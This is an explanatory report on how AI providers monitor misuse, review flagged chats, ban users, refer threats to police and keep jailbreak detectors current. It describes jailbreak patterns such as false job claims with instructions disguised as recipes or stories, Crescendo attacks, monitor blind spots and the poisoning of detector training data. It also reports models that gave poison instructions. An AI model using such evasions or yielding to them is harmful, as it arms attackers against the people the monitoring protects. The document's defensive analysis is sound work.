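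Finally, the reviewer searches for other conversations with the same pattern. Looking for an unverified claim about the user's job combined with a request to disguise technical instructions works better than matching exact words, because the next user may claim to be a locksmith and ask for a bedtime story instead of a recipe. The reviewer can also use other evidence to widen the search. After finding a Chinese operation that wrote reports on dissidents for officials, Anthropic identified a second group of accounts through the infrastructure they shared with the first.

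### A small company can do this with its own logs

The safe maker can carry out such a review without a provider's investigators, but it needs adequate records. A useful log contains the full messages and answers, their times, a code for each visitor, the monitor's scores and any documents the assistant consulted. It should also include the versions of the model and system prompt, because a reviewer can't reproduce an answer without knowing what instructions the assistant had at the time.

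Suppose the assistant has 4,000 conversations a month and the monitor flags 40. One employee could read all 40 in a day. To check for harmful conversations the monitor missed, the employee could also read a random 200 of the other 3,960. Finding none would be reassuring, but it would not prove that the monitor had caught them all. Even if 59 of the unflagged conversations (1.5%) were harmful, a sample of 200 would include none of them about one time in 20.

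Targeted searches would find rare cases more efficiently. The employee could look for visitors who kept asking, or soon came back, after the assistant declined to open a safe and gave them the service line's number. Other searches could look for conversations in which somebody claimed to work for the company, or for answers in an unexpected form, such as recipes, stories and poems. A narrow tool can be easier to monitor than a general one. A safe maker's assistant has almost no reason to write a recipe, but a provider's models write so many for people who want to cook that the provider couldn't treat recipes as suspicious.

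The company can also check claims that the provider can't. It could use its employee list to check whether a new technician had really joined the service team, and its sales records to check whether the visitor owned a safe. If the claim was false, the company could block the visitor and report the conversation to the provider.

The same method works when the provider does the flagging. Under the OpenAI and Anthropic schemes that send alerts directly to business customers, the customer's staff would have to decide whether an employee broke the rules or was doing authorised work.

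### Warnings, bans and their limits

Providers can penalise users in several ways. OpenAI lists warnings, limits on sharing content, restricted access and termination, and says it considers the severity of the violation, legal requirements and previous offences. Users who try to make ChatGPT generate child sexual abuse material now get a 24-hour suspension and a warning that directs them to help with stopping such behaviour. OpenAI permanently bans accounts that repeatedly break these rules.

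A gradual response that starts with a warning gives people who made a mistake a chance to stop, and a second attempt after a clear warning is better evidence of intent than the first. But OpenAI doesn't always warn users first. It describes its policy on assisting violence as zero tolerance, and once reviewers find an offence that warrants a ban, it aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

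A ban may come too late to undo what the model has already helped to make. Anthropic found that a subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The system was meant to monitor about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It ran on the agency's premises with locally hosted models, so banning the consultant stopped his design work with Claude but not the surveillance. In such cases, finding the project earlier would have helped more than imposing a harsher penalty.

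Notifying other companies can help when a user relies on models from several of them. The Chinese studio that ran fake dating apps used Claude for its invented characters, a smaller model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for pictures. Each provider could see only part of the operation. Anthropic gave the others the details relevant to their services, so they could investigate accounts that might have looked harmless on their own.

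### When should a provider call the police?

A ban removes a person's access to one service but doesn't allow anyone else to intervene. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account linked to Jesse Van Rootselaar for activity related to violence. The company did not tell the police because it found no sign of an imminent attack. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that she had opened a second account after the ban and that OpenAI discovered it only later.

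According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed it to report a user to the police if a human reviewer found an imminent threat to others. After the killings, the company told Canada's AI minister that it would have referred the account under its newer protocol, according to Malay Mail's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026). The risk must still be "imminent and credible", but reviewers can now find one even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a weapon and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

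That change made the threshold more flexible, but biological queries raised a different problem. On 25 July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer, and that OpenAI had closed the accounts without informing the police. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that some users received step-by-step instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow.

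According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse requests that could help someone cause harm, and that it contacts the police about imminent and credible risks. OpenAI also told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. The Journal relied partly on current and former employees of AI companies, and Pearl notes that it did not fully explain how OpenAI had detected the queries. Without seeing the conversations, outsiders can't tell how many of the users were planning harm and how many were curious, writing fiction or testing the model.

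The company had no general legal duty to report them. US law leaves most such decisions to AI companies, including whether to suspend an account or contact the authorities. A rule that requires an attack to be imminent suits a shooting better than a slow attempt to make a weapon. Someone might spend months learning to produce a toxin without ever seeming about to attack, even though investigators would find early information especially useful in such a case. A separate test for biology could consider how detailed the model's answers were and whether the user had tried to obtain materials, as well as when an attack might happen.

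OpenAI's later changes don't clearly address that problem. On 30 October 2026, the company announced tighter limits on information about past mass attacks and more caution when recent chats contain signs of possible violence. It also said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported the number itself and gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether any referral concerned biology. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and then two reports a year.

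Referrals over violence are rare compared with those for child sexual abuse. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Reviewers can recognise many abusive images by looking at them, and software can match known ones, but to assess a violent message reviewers have to predict what a person will do.

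The courts may eventually decide what duties providers have to potential victims. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the company should have warned the police about Van Rootselaar. Sharma (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has yet applied such a duty to warn to an AI company, and that every claim in the suit remains untested.

In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a legal column on the Tumbler Ridge case, 정 (2026) argues that a company that searches conversations for danger may take on more responsibility than one that never looks, which gives companies a reason not to look. Under Korean law, the company could face a negligence claim if it stayed silent and a privacy claim if it gave the conversation to the police. 정 therefore recommends settling in advance who decides whether to report and how they should assess the threat's target, details and timing,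 and keeping a tamper-proof record of the reasons. Such a record would have been useful in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the plaintiffs claim that safety staff recommended telling the police and management overruled them. OpenAI denies that a particular executive was involved.

Lowering the threshold for referrals would also send the police to more innocent people. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown compares this to automatic reporting of child abuse images, which has caught parents who photographed their children in the bath. A chat monitor similarly has to distinguish threats from role-play or fantasy. In the invented service above, more than half of the conversations that both classifiers flagged were harmless. If the company sent every flagged conversation to the police without human review, it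 would report 100 harmless ones a day.

### Mistakes, appeals and verified access

OpenAI and Anthropic both let banned users appeal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received about 398,000 appeals and reversed about 42,000 bans. It upheld roughly nine in ten of the bans that users appealed, and the reversals were 0.4% of all bans. Neither figure is the error rate of its misuse monitors, because the total includes bans for other reasons, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. Also, people who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal, and some innocent users may give up.

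Appeals also take time, and although OpenAI aims to review them within ten business days, it warns that complicated ones may take longer. Two weeks without access could seriously disrupt a company whose product depends on the model, or a researcher with a deadline. Users also need to know how to appeal. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user claims to have been mistakenly banned over ordinary administrative commands and complains that the notice contained no appeal link. Nobody has confirmed the user's story, but a clear link and a short explanation would be easy ways to avoid such problems.

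Researchers can lose access to useful answers without being banned, because their ordinary questions resemble misuse. OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, since health researchers might be unable to work. But the Journal's report suggests that permissive models also helped people they should have refused. If a provider applies a single threshold to everyone, loosening it for researchers also weakens protection against people who would misuse the answers.

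*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes to separate the two groups by verifying users, on the premise that the danger of many ambiguous questions depends on who is asking and why. The system would detect such questions, obtain reliable information about the user and then decide whether to answer. At the safe maker, a technician could sign in with a staff account and receive the full procedure, while an anonymous visitor would still get the service line's number.

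OpenAI already runs access programmes that place fewer automatic restrictions on approved researchers and organisations, and Anthropic wants to reserve the most advanced biological capabilities for such users. Verification could also make review more efficient. If half of the 100 false flags in the invented example came from verified professionals, and the service could clear them automatically, the share of flags reaching reviewers that were correct would rise from 46% to 63%.

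The word "solve" in the paper's title is too strong, though. Verification can establish that someone is a virologist but not what they intend to do, and the users in Anthropic's September biology cases were working scientists. Criminals can also steal a trusted account, which would be more valuable to them because of its broader permissions. Independent researchers and people at small institutions may struggle to prove their credentials even if their work is legitimate. Verified users still need some monitoring, with thresholds suited to their work, and applicants without a well-known employer need another way to qualify.

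A false flag may let a stranger read a user's conversation about an illness, a family conflict or an unpublished invention without the user ever learning of it. OpenAI says that its reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent of acute distress, but it shares only what the parent needs to help and doesn't share the conversations.

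The second classifier saves labour and protects privacy. Without it, reviewers in the example would read about 10,000 harmless conversations a day instead of 100. But a proper review may include the account's history. If reviewers opened 20 earlier conversations for each of the 100 false flags, they would read another 2,000 from people who had done nothing wrong. A service could reduce this intrusion by showing reviewers only the flagged exchange at first. If the case remained unclear, they could open the rest of the conversation, and then the account's history if they still needed it. The service could also hide the user's name until a reviewer had confirmed a violation, since reviewers rarely need it to judge whether an answer was harmful.

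## How do flagged interactions keep detectors up to date?

A conversation that got past a monitor is still useful after reviewers have dealt with the user, because it is an example of what the monitor misses. People who fail with one workaround try others and share the ones that succeed, so a detector that isn't updated faces more and more attacks unlike its training examples. Legitimate use also changes, which can raise the false positive rate.

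The provider may not notice this decline. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no error signal, because the correct labels usually don't arrive in real time.

A probe can also go out of date even when the attacks stay the same, because it depends on the activations of one model. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated model updates by adding noise to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier reads. With noise they describe as 2%, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with high confidence. But by the paper's formula, the 2% applies to each of about 900 numbers, so the combined noise is roughly 60% as large as the embedding. A real update might do much less damage, but retesting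 a probe whenever the model changes is still a sensible precaution.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured the decline using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked them by hand.

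The other 3,000 jailbreaks are partly simulated. They come from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on jailbreak templates that work with almost any harmful request. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, and added a different harmful request to each.

A small language model was trained on the first month of data, using human labels, and then left unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

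A second detector started from the same month of data but was retrained every week. Each week's version labelled the new prompts, and the next version trained on those labelled prompts and all the earlier data. Nobody checked the labels after the first month. The table gives averages over the test period.

| Detector | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
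| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Active monitor, jailbreaks that got a harmful answer | 4.1% | Not reported |
| Active monitor, all jailbreak attempts | 18.5% | Not reported |

Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most new ones and learn from them before they changed further. Repetition probably helped too, since the 3,000 simulated jailbreaks used only 76 templates and each template appeared about 39 times on average. Real users also copy popular jailbreaks, but a detector would have fewer chances to learn from jailbreaks that people write themselves. The study did not include multi-turn attacks or attackers who adapt to the detector.

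Self-training was much less reliable when the detector started with fewer human labels. When it had only one week of them, weekly retraining on its own labels raised the share of jailbreaks it missed from 2.0% to 2.5%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

The active monitor in the table needs no training and looks for unfamiliar jailbreaks by their effect. When the model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the harmful request from the surrounding text and replaces it with ten others, each about a different kind of harm. If the new answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor flags the surrounding text as a jailbreak.

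Piet and colleagues tested both approaches on two types of automated attack that were absent from the training data. Among attacks that got harmful answers, the active monitor caught 51% of one type and 79% of the other, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-trained detector. The two methods therefore complement each other, but the active monitor's 1% false positive rate is too high for automatic blocking. It would also have difficulty detecting the workaround in the safe maker's conversation, which is spread over five turns and has no template to reuse with another request.

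### Learning from a single example

A provider that finds a new attack usually has only a few examples of it at first. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether so few are enough to update a detector in *Rapid Response*, a study partly by Anthropic researchers. They took one successful example of each of six attack strategies, including Crescendo, and had a language model write about 1,000 variants per strategy with different harmful goals. They then trained a guard model on the variants and on harmless WildChat requests.

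Retraining reduced the success rate of the same six strategies by 99.6% on average, and that of altered versions, such as Crescendo with the user's messages in code, by 93.6%. About 12% of attacks succeeded when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with 1.3% when it trained on the full set of variants. Filters that searched for telltale wording worked well against the original strategies but lost more of their effect against altered ones.

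After retraining, the guard refused harmless requests only slightly more often. But the researchers used WildChat for both training and testing, so the guard may have partly learned what WildChat looks like. They also warn that a fast response is a poor defence when a single answer can do great harm, because the provider can react only after someone has gotten past the guard.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rapid response is now part of Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, its stricter protections for more capable models. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) proposes an alternative that updates a guard's reference material without waiting for an attack on the service. The system searches for newly published attack datasets and papers at an interval the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly.

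### An update cycle in production

The most detailed account of this practice is *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which the Chinese security company Sangfor describes how it has updated its commercial guard model since April 2026. All the results are the company's own.

A cycle starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm a new threat and collect a description and at least 30 examples. Leads come from customers, internal testing, research papers and security forums. A new threat is either a familiar request in a new form, such as a harmful question rewritten in classical Chinese, or a new subject in ordinary language, such as help with illegal gambling.

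Language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new form, they work out rules for rewriting text and apply them to harmful and harmless requests on many subjects, so the guard doesn't learn to treat classical Chinese itself as suspicious. For a new subject, the harmless examples address the same subject for a legitimate purpose, such as discouraging people from gambling.

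The safe maker could do the same with the cake recipe. In harmful variants, the user might claim to be a locksmith and ask for a bedtime story. In matched harmless conversations, a customer might ask for the battery instructions as a poem, or a new employee might ask whom to contact about training. The company would also have to run each variant through its assistant, because whether a conversation is harmful depends on the answers. Sangfor's system avoids this step because it handles only single requests and single exchanges.

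Next, Sangfor checks the labels and has the current guard classify each example eight times. It keeps every example that the guard got wrong at least once or was uncertain about, plus some of the easy ones. The gambling update raised the share of harmful requests the guard caught from 43% to 99% and cut the share of harmless ones it flagged from 18% to 1.5%. When trained only on the difficult examples, the guard caught 90% of harmful requests and flagged 8.8% of harmless ones. Piet and colleagues also got worse results when they retrained only on the prompts their detector was most uncertain about, so easy examples seem to help a detector retain what it has already learned.

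Finally, Sangfor trains a fresh copy of the base model on the material from all rounds and tests it. The cycle takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In about two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, so staff took over.

### Testing before release

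Sangfor releases a new version if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. This is a weak test for false positives. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, a guard that caught 98% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless ones would still have an F1 score of about 95%. The five-point limit also applies to each round separately, so a series of small losses could add up. In practice, one score dipped by 1.4 points, but after the sixth round the scores on the first five threats were all within 0.6 points of their original levels.

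Other detectors may lose more. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors that read a model's internal signals, including one that compares each prompt with a fixed set of harmful and harmless examples. On Llama 3, they replaced a quarter of that detector's harmful examples with examples of one attack it had almost never caught. The detector then caught every test case of that attack, but its average recall on eleven other attacks fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered average recall on the other attacks from 47% to 10% and didn't improve detection of the target attack. A control test with ordinary replacements had much smaller effects.

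The threshold also needs to be retested on real traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set that detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, it flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the false-positive rate close to 5% but lowered recall.

A provider can run a new version of a detector on live traffic without acting on its flags, as Anthropic did with its probe cascade. Reviewers could focus on conversations that only the old version or only the new one flags. If the new version adds 500 flags a day and 480 are honest questions about gambling laws, it needs more harmless training examples on that subject before release.

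Passing these tests doesn't show how well the new version will hold up against someone who studies it to find ways around it. In malware detection, which has a similar problem, *REPLICANT* (2026) found that retraining on recent samples helped with gradual change but made a hardened detector easier to evade deliberately. It proposes continuing to train against simulated evasion during each update. The nearest equivalent for a chat monitor is to have testers attack every new version.

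### The misses that reviewers never see

Most of the examples used to update a detector come from conversations that somebody noticed. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations can correct false positives but learn almost nothing about what the detector missed. Suppose a detector recognises false claims of employment but not recipes that hide instructions. Every confirmed case will then involve a false claim, so the next version will get better at detecting those claims but still miss the recipes, even though its measured precision may improve.

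Misuse on a large service is too rare for a random sample of unflagged conversations to show how much the monitor misses. In the invented service from the previous section, 100 of 10 million daily conversations are harmful. If the monitor missed all 100, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain 0.1 harmful ones on average, and about nine samples in ten would contain none. If the monitor caught 90 of the 100, the average would be 0.01, and 99 samples in 100 would contain none. Reviewers who find no harmful conversations therefore learn almost nothing about whether the monitor is good or useless, even though reading the sample would take one person most of a year.

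Sampling by score is more efficient. Suppose the monitor misses 50 of the 100 harmful conversations, and 40 of those 50 are among the 100,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Reviewers who read a random 10,000 from that group would find about four. They can then estimate the total for the group:

missed cases = cases found × conversations in the group ÷ conversations read

Here that gives 4 × 100,000 ÷ 10,000, or 40. The service can do the same for each range of scores and add the results. But the ten remaining cases are spread among 9.9 million conversations with low scores, where another sample of 10,000 would contain 0.01 of them on average. Sampling near the threshold therefore finds attacks that the monitor almost flagged but misses those it scored as safe. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that several prompt-injection detectors, including a general language model acting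 as a judge, confidently scored some attacks as safe.

### Looking for misses by other means

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Leong ran a second classifier on 49 attacks that had been altered until another classifier scored them as safe, and the second classifier flagged 37 of them. A service could send reviewers the conversations on which two detectors disagree most, though this would not reveal attacks that both miss.

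Leong also tested an alarm that compares the latest scores with earlier ones. It detected about 87% of artificial changes in traffic, but the altered traffic consisted mostly of harmful prompts. On a service where one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a new jailbreak would barely affect the overall scores, so the alarm is more likely to detect a change in what honest customers ask.

Some systems look for unfamiliar conversations instead of suspicious ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that detects unusual inputs and learns from them, typically reaching its best performance on a new attack within a few update steps. When Ming and colleagues compared it with their own system, it never detected two new kinds of misinformation because the requests looked ordinary. The selection problem applies here too, since the guard couldn't learn from threats it hadn't detected.

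Sangfor's search compares conversations by meaning. It measures how far each conversation is from the ten most similar training examples, groups the most distant conversations, and sends a group to staff once it has at least 30 members. This can reveal a new subject even if the guard classifies every request as harmless. However, a method used by one careful person might never produce a group of 30.

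Planted test cases give a more exact measure. If a provider runs 1,000 known attacks through the monitor and it flags 900, its recall on such attacks is about 90%, give or take two percentage points. The result applies only to the kinds of attack in the test, and an average can hide near-total failure on one kind. One detector in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests caught 74% of attacks on Llama 3 averaged over twelve types, but only 0.2% of one type. Providers should report recall for each type separately.

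A provider can estimate how the monitor would handle new attacks by training it on all but one type of attack, testing it on the type left out, and repeating this for every type. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) uses this method. It is a fairer test of unfamiliar attacks than a random split of the data, though new attacks may differ more from the training examples than the known types differ from each other.

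Outside testers, like those in Anthropic's reward programme, can find attacks that nobody at the company thought to plant. Peng and colleagues recommend such programmes as a source of new cases for rapid response. However, testers look for what is rewarded, so a programme that pays for answers about biological weapons will reveal little about fraud or a hidden safe-opening procedure.

Leads from other companies, such as OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan political tweets, are useful because they don't depend on the provider's own monitor. The provider can also use them to roughly estimate the monitor's recall. If it finds 20 harmful accounts through these leads and its monitor had already flagged 12 of them, the monitor's recall on that kind of misuse may be around 60%. Twenty accounts are too few for a precise estimate, and misuse that other companies notice may be easier to detect than the rest.

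### Wrong labels in the training data

Finding a missed case helps only if it is labeled correctly. In the invented service, reviewers confirm 81 of the 100 harmful conversations each day and wrongly label five harmless ones as harmful. If the service treats every other conversation as harmless, its training data will include 19 harmful conversations labeled harmless. Those 19 are a tiny share of 10 million, but they are the cases the monitor most needs to be trained on. It is safer to leave unreviewed conversations out of the harmless examples if they resemble a confirmed attack or come from an account under investigation.

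Published datasets have similar errors. When Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 supposed jailbreaks from one collection, they kept only about 900. Many of the others were stories written to get explicit content, or jailbreaks that worked for only one request. They also found 54 jailbreaks among the WildChat prompts they had intended to use as harmless examples.

Automatic judges can be wrong too. Tehabsim and colleagues manually reviewed 40 answers that a widely used judge had labelled harmful, and only three met their stricter standard, which required help that someone could act on. Some of the other 37 might still break a provider's rules, but a provider that wants to block useful instructions shouldn't train its monitor on labels that count every alarming answer as a successful attack.

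Self-training can reinforce a detector's mistakes. If a detector labels harmless questions about lock repair as harmful, its next version trains on those labels and may flag similar questions with more confidence. Human reviewers can interrupt this by checking a sample of the new labels every round, including some that the detector assigned with high confidence.

Attackers may have planted some of the wrong examples. Huang and colleagues showed that attackers who corrupt 1% of the training data through the attacks they submit can make a retrained classifier block harmless subjects or miss real attacks. Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start of Sangfor's cycle partly for this reason, but a service also needs to check the examples it generates from a confirmed case. It should keep a test set with reliable human labels out of training and use it to compare each new version with the last.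 Sangfor starts each round from the same base model, so if an update goes badly, it can return to the previous version and remove the faulty examples before trying again.
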